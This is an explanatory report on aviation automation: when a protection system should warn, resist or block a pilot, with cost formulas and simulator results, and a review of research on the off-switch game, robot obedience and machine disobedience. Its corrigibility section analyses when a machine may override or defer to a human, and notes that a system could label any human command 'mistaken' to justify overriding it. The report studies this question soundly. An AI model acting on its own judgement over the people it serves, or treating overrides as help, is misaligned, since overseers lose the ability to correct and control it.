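The probability that the system is wrong is the same for all three responses, but the consequences differ. A wrong warning distracts the pilot. Wrong soft protection makes the pilot use more force, and wrong hard protection prevents the pilot from carrying out a safe command.

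The formulas use a single number for h, although it probably depends on why the pilot gave the command. A pilot who knocked the stick by accident will usually welcome a warning, but one who is sure the aircraft is flying too fast may dismiss a stall warning as false. Inagaki (2011) notes in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* that drivers may likewise disregard a warning because they interpret it reasonably but wrongly.

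A person may also have no way to check a warning. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a driver on a dark night whose car warns of an obstacle ahead. The driver sees nothing and suspects a false alarm. A pilot in cloud who gets a terrain warning is in much the same position. In both situations, h may be low when the warning is most valuable.

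### A worked example

Suppose the system detects 95% of wrong commands (d = 0.95) and 98% of dangers (r = 0.98), but also wrongly detects danger in 2% of safe situations (f = 0.02). Pilots heed 60% of warnings (h = 0.6) and yield to resistance 80% of the time (s = 0.8). These values are invented. Assume also that every dangerous command leads to an accident unless the system prevents it.

| Response | Accidents prevented | Wrong interventions, as a share of safe commands |
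|---|---|---|
| Warning | 56% | 1.9% |
| Soft protection | 74% | 1.9% |
| Hard protection | 93% | 1.9% |

The case for hard protection is weaker when dangerous commands are rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a million commands include 1,000 dangerous ones and 999,000 safe ones. Hard protection prevents 931 accidents, about 372 more than the 559 a warning prevents. But with either method the system also intervenes wrongly on 18,981 safe commands, and hard protection blocks them instead of only triggering a warning.

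Hard protection is therefore better only if

372 × cost of an accident > 18,981 × extra cost of a wrong block over a wrong warning

or, in other words, if an accident costs more than about 51 times that extra cost. By the same calculation, hard protection is better than soft protection only if an accident costs more than about 102 times the extra cost of a wrong hard block over wrong resistance.

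Although losing an airliner is far worse than briefly blocking a safe command, the factor of 51 may be hard to exceed because a wrong block can itself cause an accident. If more than one in 51 wrong blocks caused an accident, and wrong warnings caused none, hard protection would lead to more accidents than a warning would. The wrong interventions on Qantas 72 and the Lufthansa A321 did not end in crashes, but both began above 30,000 feet, where the pilots had room to recover. The same dives shortly after take-off would probably have been fatal.

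If p is the share of commands that are dangerous, the general formula for the threshold is

threshold = (1 − p)/p × f / (r × (1 − h))

The detection rate d does not affect the threshold, because detecting more commands increases correct and wrong interventions in the same proportion. A designer who wants to justify hard protection should therefore try to reduce false dangers. Halving f to 1% would halve the threshold. Better warnings would raise the threshold, to about 204 if pilots heeded 90% of them. Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000) uses the same kind of reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Its criterion combines the rates of misses and false alarms, how harmful each is, and how common failures are.

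In the example, only about one intervention in 21 is correct. The system can improve on this if it uses what it has inferred about this particular pilot instead of the average over all commands. If q is the probability that the command is dangerous, given all the evidence, the threshold becomes

threshold = (1 − q) / (q × (1 − h))

For the hard push after a night take-off, the system estimated a 68% probability that the pilot held a false belief. If such a belief always makes the push dangerous, the threshold falls from 51 to about 1.2. Inferring the pilot's beliefs can therefore affect the choice of response far more than moderately improving the sensors would.

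The calculation still divides commands into safe and dangerous, although a dangerous command can be the best one available. Inagaki (2018) gives an example in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？*, a Japanese essay on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error. A petrol tanker brakes suddenly just ahead of a car whose driver can't stop in time. Swerving into the next lane may then be the lesser risk, even with another car approaching, but a system that blocks every unsafe lane change would prevent it. Inagaki concludes that hard protection works if designers can guarantee that the machine's judgement is never wrong.

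### When both checks fail together

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the system's errors about the person's behaviour are independent of its errors about the situation. In a cockpit, one faulty sensor could cause both. Suppose an attitude sensor wrongly reports that the aircraft has rolled slowly into a steep bank. The system then detects a danger. A motion model using the same data calculates that the roll was too gentle for the pilot to feel, so the system also infers that the pilot wrongly believes the wings are level. The two results seem to confirm each other, although the same fault caused both.

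Assuming that the errors are independent makes little difference in the worked example. However closely the errors were linked, hard protection would prevent between 93% and 95% of accidents, and wrong interventions could not exceed 2% of safe commands. Because the pilot really has given the command, a wrong intervention takes only one mistake, the false detection of danger.

Independence between errors matters much more if the system intervenes only when two checks agree. If it falsely detects danger in 2% of cases and wrongly infers that the pilot is mistaken in 5%, independent errors would coincide in 0.1% of cases. But if a faulty sensor causes half of the false danger detections and always causes a wrong inference about the pilot's belief as well, the errors would coincide in about 1% of cases, ten times as often.

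Inagaki and Sheridan say there is a negligible chance that the system would falsely detect both a lane change and a danger at the same moment. This relies on the two errors being independent, which is reasonable if separate sensors monitor the driver and the traffic. If the sensors are shared, designers would have to measure how often the two errors occur together.

An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A rate of 2% could mean one false danger in every 50 commands on every flight, or a false danger for every command on one flight in 50. The formulas give the same result for both. A common-cause failure tends to produce the second pattern. Hard protection does much more harm in that case, because the pilot can't get a safe command through by trying again. The frozen vanes on the Lufthansa A321 kept its protection active for nearly an hour.

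Soft protection is safer in such a case because the pilot can always override it. A pilot who keeps pushing against the resistance also gives the system new evidence that the command may be right. The off-switch game, a model of when a machine should let a person overrule it, formalizes this idea.

### As time runs out

A pilot has to notice a warning, understand it and act, so h depends on how many seconds are left. TCAS advises a manoeuvre 15 to 35 seconds before the other aircraft would be closest, and pilots should respond within 5 seconds. An enhanced ground proximity warning comes 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact. Results from driving therefore understate how well warnings would work in much of aviation, though not in a dive just after take-off.

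In the worked example, the threshold for hard protection changes as follows:

| Time left | Warnings heeded in time | Accident must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Ample | 95% | 408 times the extra cost of a wrong block |
| Short | 60% | 51 times |
| Less than the pilot's reaction time | 0% | 20 times |

The threshold never falls below 20, however little time is left, because a lack of time makes the warning useless but does not make the system's estimate more accurate.

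Automatic action can also start later than a useful warning. Suppose a recovery takes 3 seconds and the pilot needs another 5 to react. A warning must come at least 8 seconds before the recovery has to be complete, but the system could wait until 3 seconds before and use the extra 5 seconds to collect evidence. Inagaki and Sheridan note that waiting can reduce false detections of danger but leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning. In the night take-off example, two more seconds of observation could raise the system's estimate of the probability that the pilot holds a false belief, or sharply lower it.

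Early warnings may lead people to rely on them. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* compared an early collision alarm with one that sounded when each driver would normally have braked. In simulator trials in which the car ahead braked hardest, distracted drivers crashed in 10 of 200 trials without an alarm, 3 of 200 with the personally timed alarm and none of 200 with the early one. But with the early alarm, drivers seemed to brake when they heard it instead of when they saw danger, which would leave them exposed if the alarm failed.

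Inagaki describes an experiment that tested such a failure. Twenty students drove a simulator with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. In seven consecutive trials, an alert correctly signalled that they had to brake harder than the cruise control could. In the next trial, the car ahead braked sharply but no alert came, and the students responded significantly later than before. A pilot who has learned to expect a warning may similarly take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

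### An engine failure at take-off

Inagaki's analysis of engine failure during take-off shows how the best choice can change within seconds. For each take-off, the crew uses a decision speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The pilot should stop if an engine fails below V1, but continue and then make an emergency landing if it fails at or above V1.

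The rule is simple but hard to apply, because the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide whether to stop and begin to reduce thrust. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, and the alert may be false.

Inagaki's model includes false alerts, misunderstandings by the pilot and the possibility that the pilot hesitates. It assigns costs to wrong and late decisions, which vary with the situation, and compares the expected loss when the pilot decides with the loss when the computer does. From this, Inagaki proved that neither should always have authority:

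- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed.
- In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

A pilot who pauses to check the alert far below V1 can still stop on the runway, but close to V1 even a brief hesitation can turn a safe stop into an overrun.

The result supports automatic action most clearly for a pilot who is unsure, rather than one who is confident and wrong. Take-off also suits automation unusually well, because there are only two options and the crew knows in advance the speed that separates them. A system that opposes a pull on the stick in cloud has many more possible responses, and there is no agreed speed at which the right one changes.

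The display is part of the difficulty. A pilot who sees "Engine failure" should stop before V1 but continue after it, and so has to interpret the message under pressure. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" instead, and found it more effective than a conventional one. But Inagaki reports that, in experiments by the same three researchers, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

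The "Go" or "Abort" message is still only a level 4 suggestion, and a designer can combine it with stronger responses. For cars, Inagaki proposes three layers of help. The system first improves the driver's view of the situation, then alerts the driver if their behaviour doesn't fit the situation. It acts automatically only if the mismatch continues or almost no time is left.

### Whether people accept being blocked

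*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai) compared warnings, automatic action and no help in a driving simulator. Both kinds of help prevented accidents. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept hard protection, which cancelled their steering when they tried to change lanes, although it prevented more accidents than a warning.

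Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so drivers weren't reacting to wrong interventions. Pilots of real aircraft would know of cases in which a protection had acted on bad data, which would probably make them more reluctant to accept one. Inagaki and colleagues also found that drivers accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them, which supports announcing an action, as at level 6.5.

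In a later simulator experiment on cars hidden in a blind spot, however, drivers accepted hard protection as readily as soft protection, and hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection or a warning.

Soft protection is an obvious compromise, but it can also mislead. Itoh reports a simulator test in which the steering wheel became slightly heavier when a lane change was dangerous. The test covered four traffic situations:

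| Situation | Crashes without help | With a warning | With soft protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| II | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| III | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| IV | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In the last two situations, one vehicle was in the driver's blind spot and another was visible in the mirror. Itoh believes that a driver who crashed with soft protection thought the resistance concerned the visible vehicle and so missed the hidden one. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) conclude more generally in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* that incorrect reasoning under uncertainty can weaken soft protection. The test had too few crashes to show whether resistance or a warning works better overall. But it reveals a risk for the cockpit, where a pilot who feels the stick resist may form a second false belief, about what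 the resistance is meant to prevent.

Practice and training can reduce such misunderstandings. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, had 42 people drive a simulator once a week for four weeks. If another car was hidden in the blind spot, the car's collision avoidance system disconnected the steering wheel from the tyres and steered the car itself. For three less severe hazards, it sounded an alarm and made the wheel stiffer. Each week included 168 dangerous lane changes in total.

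| Week | Help and preparation | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No help | 77 |
| 2 | Help, after reading a short manual | 26 |
| 3 | Help, after training with an illustrated manual | 8 |
| 4 | Help, after practical training with an instructor | 0 |

Even with hard protection, 9 of the 42 blind-spot cases in week 2 ended in a crash, which here means that the cars came within one second of colliding. Hard protection controlled the steering but left the speed to the driver. Drivers also made larger steering movements that week than they had without help, and Muslim and Itoh suggest that the drivers did not yet understand what the system was doing. The movements became much smaller after training.

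The experiment could not separate the effect of training from that of practice, because everyone went through the weeks in the same order and met the same kinds of hazard repeatedly, with no untrained group for comparison. The effect on acceptance was less clear than the effect on safety. Trust and acceptance rose from week 2 to week 3, then fell in week 4 (p = 0.0501, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance), even though that was the only week without a crash.

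## When to defer to a pilot who seems mistaken

A pilot's command can be right even when every sensor works and the system classifies it as dangerous. A pilot who smells smoke may dive towards the nearest runway, and one who sees a glider ahead may bank more steeply than the system's limits allow. The pilot may also have a goal that nobody has entered into the flight computer, such as reaching a closed airfield because a passenger is having a heart attack. In such cases the system does best to defer, letting the command stand even though it contradicts the system's own estimate. These cases are hard to distinguish from a graveyard spiral, in which a pilot may give mistaken commands with just as much conviction.

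### The pilot's legal authority

The current US rule, 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and gives them final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general operating rules, such as a speed limit, as far as the emergency demands. The regulator can ask for a written report afterwards.

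The international equivalent is Annex 2 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the *Rules of the Air* issued by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. As quoted in *Pilot in command (PIC)*, Annex 2 gives the pilot final authority over the aircraft while in command, and responsibility "whether manipulating the controls or not". The pilot may depart from the rules when safety makes this absolutely necessary. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats the clause on final authority word for word.

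These rules determine which person decides, but they do not require the aircraft to follow every movement of the stick. Airlines legally fly the A330 under all of them, even though its normal flight-control law limits the pilot's commands. A separate American rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) grants airline captains authority "without limitation", but that authority is over the other crew members and their duties.

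There is also a moral argument for deference. It is unfair to hold people responsible for an outcome they had no power to change. If the captain is responsible for the flight, a system that blocks the captain's commands leaves the captain responsible for the system's mistakes. For example, it would be unfair to blame the pilots of Qantas 72 for a dive during which their sidesticks had no effect.

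Inagaki and Sheridan accept that authority and responsibility belong together, but they point out that a person may have full authority and too little time to use it. Blaming that person is no fairer than blaming someone without authority. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi makes the same point about people who lack the information or the technical means to control the outcome, and argues that responsibility should extend to the designer, manufacturer, operator and regulator.

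The fairness argument shows that whoever has the authority should also bear the responsibility, but it doesn't show that the pilot must always have both. If a system takes control in the last three seconds before an impact, its manufacturer could bear responsibility for those three seconds. Yi proposes that regulators and operators define in advance which emergency decisions a machine may take alone, subject to review afterwards. This would give the machine something like the emergency clause pilots already have.

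### The off-switch game

Legal authority does not determine when deference leads to better outcomes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the more general question of when a machine built to help a person does better by letting that person overrule it.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for them. In a cockpit, the action might be an automatic recovery from a dive. The system could take over, do nothing, or announce the recovery and let the pilot accept or refuse it.

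Let U be the value of the action, with switching off worth 0. A human who always judges correctly allows the action only when U is positive, so

value of waiting = average of max(U, 0)

Waiting for the human's decision is always worth at least as much as acting at once (the average of U, the value of the action) or switching off. It is worth strictly more than both if U could be either positive or negative. Waiting is better even when the robot is almost certain that the action is good, because the human will refuse in the rare case where it is bad.

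The result depends on the robot being unsure and the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler's judgement is poor.

Most pilots fall between the perfect human and the toddler. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recovery has a 90% chance of being right, in which case it is worth +10. Otherwise it is worth −20. Acting at once is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the pilot decides, and chooses wrongly with probability e, the value is

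0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

Deference is better as long as 9 − 11e is greater than 7, which means that e must be below 2/11, or about 18%.

| Pilot's error rate | Value of letting the pilot decide | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| 18% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 7.0 |

More generally, if the recovery is right with probability p, gains G when right and loses L when wrong, and acting at once is better than doing nothing, the pilot should decide if

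e < (1 − p)L / (pG + (1 − p)L)

The limit depends heavily on the system's confidence in its own data. In the earlier example of three airspeed probes in icing, assuming that the probes fail independently gave odds of 333 to 1 that the pilot was wrong. With the same gain and loss as above, the pilot should decide only if e is below 0.6%. Including the common cause lowered the odds to 9.7 to 1, which raises the limit to 17%. A designer who overlooks common-cause failures will therefore build a system that almost never defers.

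Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the opposite mistake, programming a robot to be more uncertain than the evidence warrants, makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When the pilot's errors are not random

The calculation above uses one error rate for two different mistakes. If x is the probability that the pilot refuses a needed recovery and y is the probability that the pilot accepts a wrong one, deference is worth 9(1 − x) − 2y. Even if the pilot never accepts a wrong recovery, deference is better than acting at once only if the pilot refuses fewer than 22% of the needed ones.

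A pilot with an unrecognised illusion would probably refuse far more often than that. If x is 80% and y is zero, deference is worth only 1.8. The decision to defer should therefore be based on how pilots decide once they are already in conflict with the instruments, rather than on the average pilot's record.

The 90% in the example should already account for the pilot's original command, so a pilot who merely repeats it adds no new evidence. Waiting is worthwhile only if the announcement makes mistaken pilots look again, and in this example it would have to change the minds of at least 78% of them.

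Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a more convenient kind of error, in which people go wrong mainly when little is at stake:

P(human allows the action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β means more random choices. With β = 5, the pilot would refuse 12% of needed recoveries and accept 2% of wrong ones, and deference would be worth 7.9. But disorientation can produce the worst errors when the stakes are highest.

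Later work has relaxed this assumption. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of human error and any belief the robot has about U, and finds that the best choice depends on only five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to two probabilities, that the human acts rationally and that the human prefers the action, much as in the example above.

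Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the human send the machine messages about the human's preferences. They consider several kinds of limited rationality, and show that the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. They also study cases where sending a message has a downside, as a spoken explanation would in a dive. *The Oversight Game* (2025) replaces the single choice with a sequence in which the machine can act or ask at every step. This is closer to flight, where a pilot who refuses a recovery may welcome it five seconds later.

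### Disobeying orders with an incomplete model

In the off-switch game the machine makes a proposal and the human responds, but in a cockpit the pilot's command usually comes first. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this sequence. A human who knows what they want, but sometimes chooses badly, gives a robot a series of orders. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much the human cares about each feature of the outcome, then takes the action that seems best.

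If the robot's model of the human is correct, the robot does at least as well on average by acting on its best estimate as by obeying every order, and it does better unless the human is perfectly rational. The robot eventually gains most with the least rational humans, although it also takes longer to learn from their orders.

This advantage can disappear when the model is incomplete. In simulations in which the human cared about ten features, a robot missing some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

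If a system has no smoke detector and considers only height, speed and attitude, an emergency descent because of smoke may look like a mistake. The same thing happens when the system's list of possible explanations leaves out the true one. In the earlier example of a hard push after a night take-off, the probability that the pilot held a false belief was 68%. If the designer had left deliberate action off the list, it would have been 86% on the same evidence. A cockpit system should therefore always allow some probability that the pilot has a reason the system cannot sense.

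Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect a poor model. The robot obeys the first ten orders while checking how often its own estimate would have led it to the same action. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. A cockpit system could likewise run silently on ordinary flights while engineers count how often it would have opposed a command that turned out to be fine.

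"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should, for now, err on the side of obedience. This conclusion applies well when the system does not know the pilot's goals, but less well when the pilot is disoriented, because the paper's model assumes that humans always perceive their situation correctly.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a user wants an assistant to run some code that deletes files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

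| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old version should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative. A user with the new version should agree. This plan is worth 1 on average. A better plan, worth 1.75, is for the assistant to run old code at once and ask only about new code. The user can then infer from the question that the code is new.

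A perfectly rational user can be better off with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make the decision alone. In a cockpit, neither side knows everything the other does, because the system has data from accelerometers and angle-of-attack vanes, while the pilot can see outside, hear the radio and notice smells.

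If either the pilot or the automated system could give the other all its information, the other could decide. There is rarely time for that in an emergency, but a few words can help a lot, as the call "traffic ahead" did after the hard push at night.

An assistant does not always defer more when the human has better information. Garber and colleagues describe a variant in which the user learns the exact version number instead of only its first digit. The best plan's value rises from 1 to 1.33, yet the assistant asks less often. These plans require the user to understand what a question from the assistant implies. If the user ignores this, extra information can make the outcome worse. A pilot who never considers why a protection has not activated is in a similar position to this user.

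Guide dogs learn to disobey commands that would lead their handler into danger. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model this as a game between a leader, who can recognise actions that reach the goal, and a follower, who can also tell which actions are harmful. The follower's best policy is to block harmful actions and obey all others, which does not require knowing the leader's goal. Likewise, a cockpit protection that could reliably identify harm would not need to infer the pilot's goals.

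But the follower can also end up in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of situations from which no harmless action leads to the goal. The follower then blocks one harmful action after another, and the leader never reaches the goal. In the game this can go on forever, but an aircraft runs out of fuel. If a system blocked every approach to the only runway within reach because of the crosswind, it would prevent a bad landing there but cause a worse one elsewhere when the fuel ran out. When deciding whether to obey, the system has to include the harm that refusing would cause.

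The follower in this game never misjudges a danger, and the dangers never change. Real systems make mistakes, and *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) concludes that human operators should sometimes reject a machine's refusal, which is an argument for soft protection. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) adds that how far a machine may disobey should depend on its level of autonomy.

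### What the pilot wants and what the pilot believes

The case for deference is strongest when the disagreement is about goals. The captain should decide whether to risk damaging the aircraft to save a dying passenger, and better sensors would not settle the question. The case is weaker when the disagreement is about a fact, such as whether the left wing is down, because being in command does not make a pilot's belief correct.

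In a graveyard spiral, the pilot pulls back only to stop losing height. A system that levels the wings before raising the nose goes against the pilot's command but does what the pilot wants. If the pilot knows about the bank and is turning hard to avoid a glider, the same intervention overrides the pilot's goal.

A command given under a false belief is weak evidence of what the pilot wants. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, illustrate this with a person choosing where to eat while a noodle shop is closed. The person's route may show that they were hoping for noodles if they think the shop is open, but the same route reveals nothing about whether they like noodles if they know it is closed.

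A pilot's belief about the bank can greatly change what a hard pull on the controls implies about the pilot's goal. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a pilot in a steep, descending turn wants to stop the descent and a 5% chance that the pilot wants to turn more tightly. A pilot who knows about the bank would have a 50% chance of pulling hard to tighten the turn, but only a 5% chance of doing so to stop the descent, because they would level the wings first. A hard pull then raises the probability that the pilot wants a tighter turn from 5% to 34%. A pilot who feels level would have an 80% chance of pulling hard to stop the descent and a 1% chance of doing so to turn, so the same pull lowers that probability from 5% to less than 0.1%.

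Reddy and colleagues simulated a user navigating a grid with a false belief about how its moves worked. A standard method that assumed the user's beliefs were correct inferred the wrong goals. When the researchers estimated the user's beliefs first, they could infer its goals accurately.

*BASIS* (2026) applies the distinction between a person's goal and their literal request to AI assistants. In one example, a programmer sees an error message about a missing software package and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. The right response is to switch environments, which serves the programmer's goal.

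An automated system does not always need to respond to a pilot's false belief. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a person's false belief until the belief interferes with what the person is doing. When a man cannot find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. This restraint would spare pilots many needless interruptions, but waiting is riskier in the air because a false belief, such as that the aircraft cannot stall, may do no harm for hours and then become dangerous within seconds.

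Sometimes the system would have to override a pilot's goal. In 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately flew an A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. He had no false belief to correct, and the off-switch game cannot justify stopping him, because its robot serves only the person who holds the switch. The justification is the need to protect the other people on the aircraft, and a designer who relies on it should say so and not describe the override as correcting a mistake.

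### Whether "mistaken" can excuse any override

The risk of letting a system discount mistaken commands is that it could attribute a false belief to the pilot whenever a command conflicts with its estimate, and treat overriding the pilot as help. The more often it did this, the weaker the pilot's final authority would become.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A pilot who pulls the nose up may want to climb and be acting sensibly, or may want to descend and be doing the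 opposite of what would achieve it.

The observer needs some assumption about what people want, or how they go wrong, that does not come from the pilot's behaviour. Watching the pilot for longer does not remove this need, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the pilot would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation does not remove it either, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the explanation hardly any more complicated.

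Such assumptions are easier to defend in a cockpit than in most other settings. Nearly all pilots want to survive and land safely. The flight plan and the latest clearance give more specific goals, and research on the inner ear narrows down which illusions a given manoeuvre can cause. The objection is therefore strong against a system that looks only at the pilot's commands, but much weaker against one that has other evidence.

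Designers could require the system to discount a command only if it has evidence of a specific false belief from something other than the disputed command. In a graveyard spiral, the motion model might predict, before the pilot pulls back on the controls, that the pilot feels level, and the gaze record might show no recent look at the attitude indicator. If a pilot has just rolled briskly to avoid a glider, the model would predict no such illusion, so the system would have no grounds for treating the command as a mistake. The motion model must also not depend on the sensors in dispute.

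Asking whether the pilot is sure would not provide this evidence because, by Ahrenbach's axioms, a pilot would answer yes whether their belief was true or false. It would be more useful to ask something that a mistaken pilot and a correct one would answer differently, such as which wing is low.

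## Correcting the pilot's belief

If the system has a few seconds to spare and good evidence that a pilot's belief is false, it can try to correct the belief before opposing the pilot's command. Blocking a command leaves the belief in place, so the pilot may repeat the command as soon as the block ends.

### What a correction can consist of

The system can state the aircraft's true condition, contradict the assumption behind the pilot's mistake, give a command, or remove information that competes for the pilot's attention.

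| Correction | Example | What the system must get right | Main weakness when time is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | "Right wing low" | Its estimate of the aircraft's state | The pilot still has to work out what to do |
| Contradicted assumption | "Stall protection is off" | Its inference about what the pilot believes | It may address a belief the pilot does not hold |
| Command | "Roll left" | The aircraft's state and the pilot's goal | The pilot may obey without learning why |
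| Removal of information | Blanking or dimming a display | Its judgement of what the pilot can do without | It may hide something the pilot needs |

A message that describes the aircraft's true state is the easiest kind to check, because the pilot can compare it with the instruments. But the attitude indicator already shows which wing is low, so the message helps mainly by getting the pilot to look at the indicator.

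Contradicting a pilot's false assumption works well for mode confusion. On Air France 447, the computers could have announced "Stall protection is off" regardless of what the iced probes measured. A pilot who thought the aircraft could not stall would then have had a reason to take the stall warning seriously.

A command saves the most time because the pilot does not have to work out the right action from the aircraft's state. Small and colleagues argue that reliable commands are therefore better than status displays in an emergency. But they also describe an experiment by van Erp and colleagues in which people tried to hold a steady heading after a long turn had left them with a false sense of turning. Vibrations on the skin helped equally whether they signalled the state or the command.

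The spoken command "roll left" has only one meaning, whereas a tone in the left ear could mean "go left" or "danger on the left". Speech can also reach a pilot whose eyes are busy. Small and colleagues had recordings of two incidents in which someone outside the aircraft talked a disoriented pilot through the recovery by radio.

If the system's own data are in doubt, it should not report an attitude or give a command based on them, but it can still warn "airspeed unreliable".

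### Interventions that grow stronger

SOAS, the cockpit system that Alion built around its illusion detector, was to start with the least intrusive correction and add stronger ones only if the situation got worse. Small and colleagues planned this order:

1. An icon on the pilot's display points in the direction of the correct stick movement.
2. A distinctive tone means "disorientation suspected".
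3. A vest vibrates all over, with the same meaning.
4. A distinctive, harmless smell gives the same message again.
5. If the aircraft is in an attitude that would end in a crash, a voice gives recovery commands. The vest gives them instead if the pilot is busy listening to something else.
6. The aircraft recovers automatically. As a last resort the system ejects the pilot, or in a civil aircraft deploys a parachute for the whole aeroplane.

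The choice depends on how confident the system is that the pilot is disoriented, how close the aircraft is to a crash, and which of the pilot's senses are free. During radio traffic, for example, SOAS would avoid sound and use the display or the vest. It might not intervene at all if the pilot was dodging a missile.

Small and colleagues' overriding rule was to do no harm. They thought a wrong or mistimed cue was worse than none, so they spent most of their effort on detection. They never tested the smell cue, and Wickens and colleagues acknowledged in 2007 that nobody had yet evaluated the full system, in which detection triggers the corrections in real time.

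SOAS would stop intervening once pitch, bank and the gap between the felt and actual rates of turn had stayed within set limits for a set time. This rule checks that the aircraft has recovered and that the inner ear has probably settled, but not what the pilot believes.

### Testing the icon, the voice and the vest

The researchers tested three of the corrections separately. In the first experiment, 22 people at the US Air Force Academy used a desktop computer to recover a simulated F-16 from unusual attitudes. In a later summary, Wickens and colleagues call them trained pilots, but according to the full report, 15 were novices and seven were experienced cadets, such as gliding instructors. The icon was a diamond that stretched in the direction the participant should move the stick.

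With the icon, participants began to move the stick after about 1.0 second instead of 1.3, and they rolled the wrong way less than a third as often. But the icon did not significantly shorten the whole recovery, which took 10 to 13 seconds on average.

The same experiment compared the F-16's usual attitude symbols with a newer design that showed attitude as an arc. Recovery took 1.9 seconds longer with the arc. The delay was longer for the experienced group (about 3.0 seconds) than for the novices (1.5 seconds), probably because the arc moved differently from the displays they knew. A correction in an unfamiliar format may slow down the pilots with the most practice.

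In the second experiment, 12 Air Force pilots with fighter experience sat in a stationary F-16 simulator. Their head-up display went blank for two seconds and came back showing the aircraft partly or almost completely upside down, with its nose 30 to 75 degrees below the horizon. They recovered using the normal display, the icon, the icon and a voice, or the icon and a vest. To command a roll to the right, the vest sent a vibration across the chest from left to right.

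All three aids shortened the time to the first roll by tenths of a second. The voice and the vest each worked better than the icon alone when the aircraft was within about 15 degrees of fully inverted (p = 0.04), but not when it was about 60 degrees from inverted.

Wrong first rolls were rare. The report gives a total of 14 in 384 trials, although its breakdown adds up to 15: eight with the normal display, one with the icon alone, two with the voice and four with the vest. Some form of command seems to help, but these numbers are too small to rank the icon, voice and vest.

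None of the aids clearly shortened the full recovery, which averaged around 40 seconds. They also did not prevent crashes, since the nine crashes were spread almost evenly over the four conditions. Eight pilots liked the voice best, two preferred the icon and nobody chose the vest, although the vest had worked about as well as the voice.

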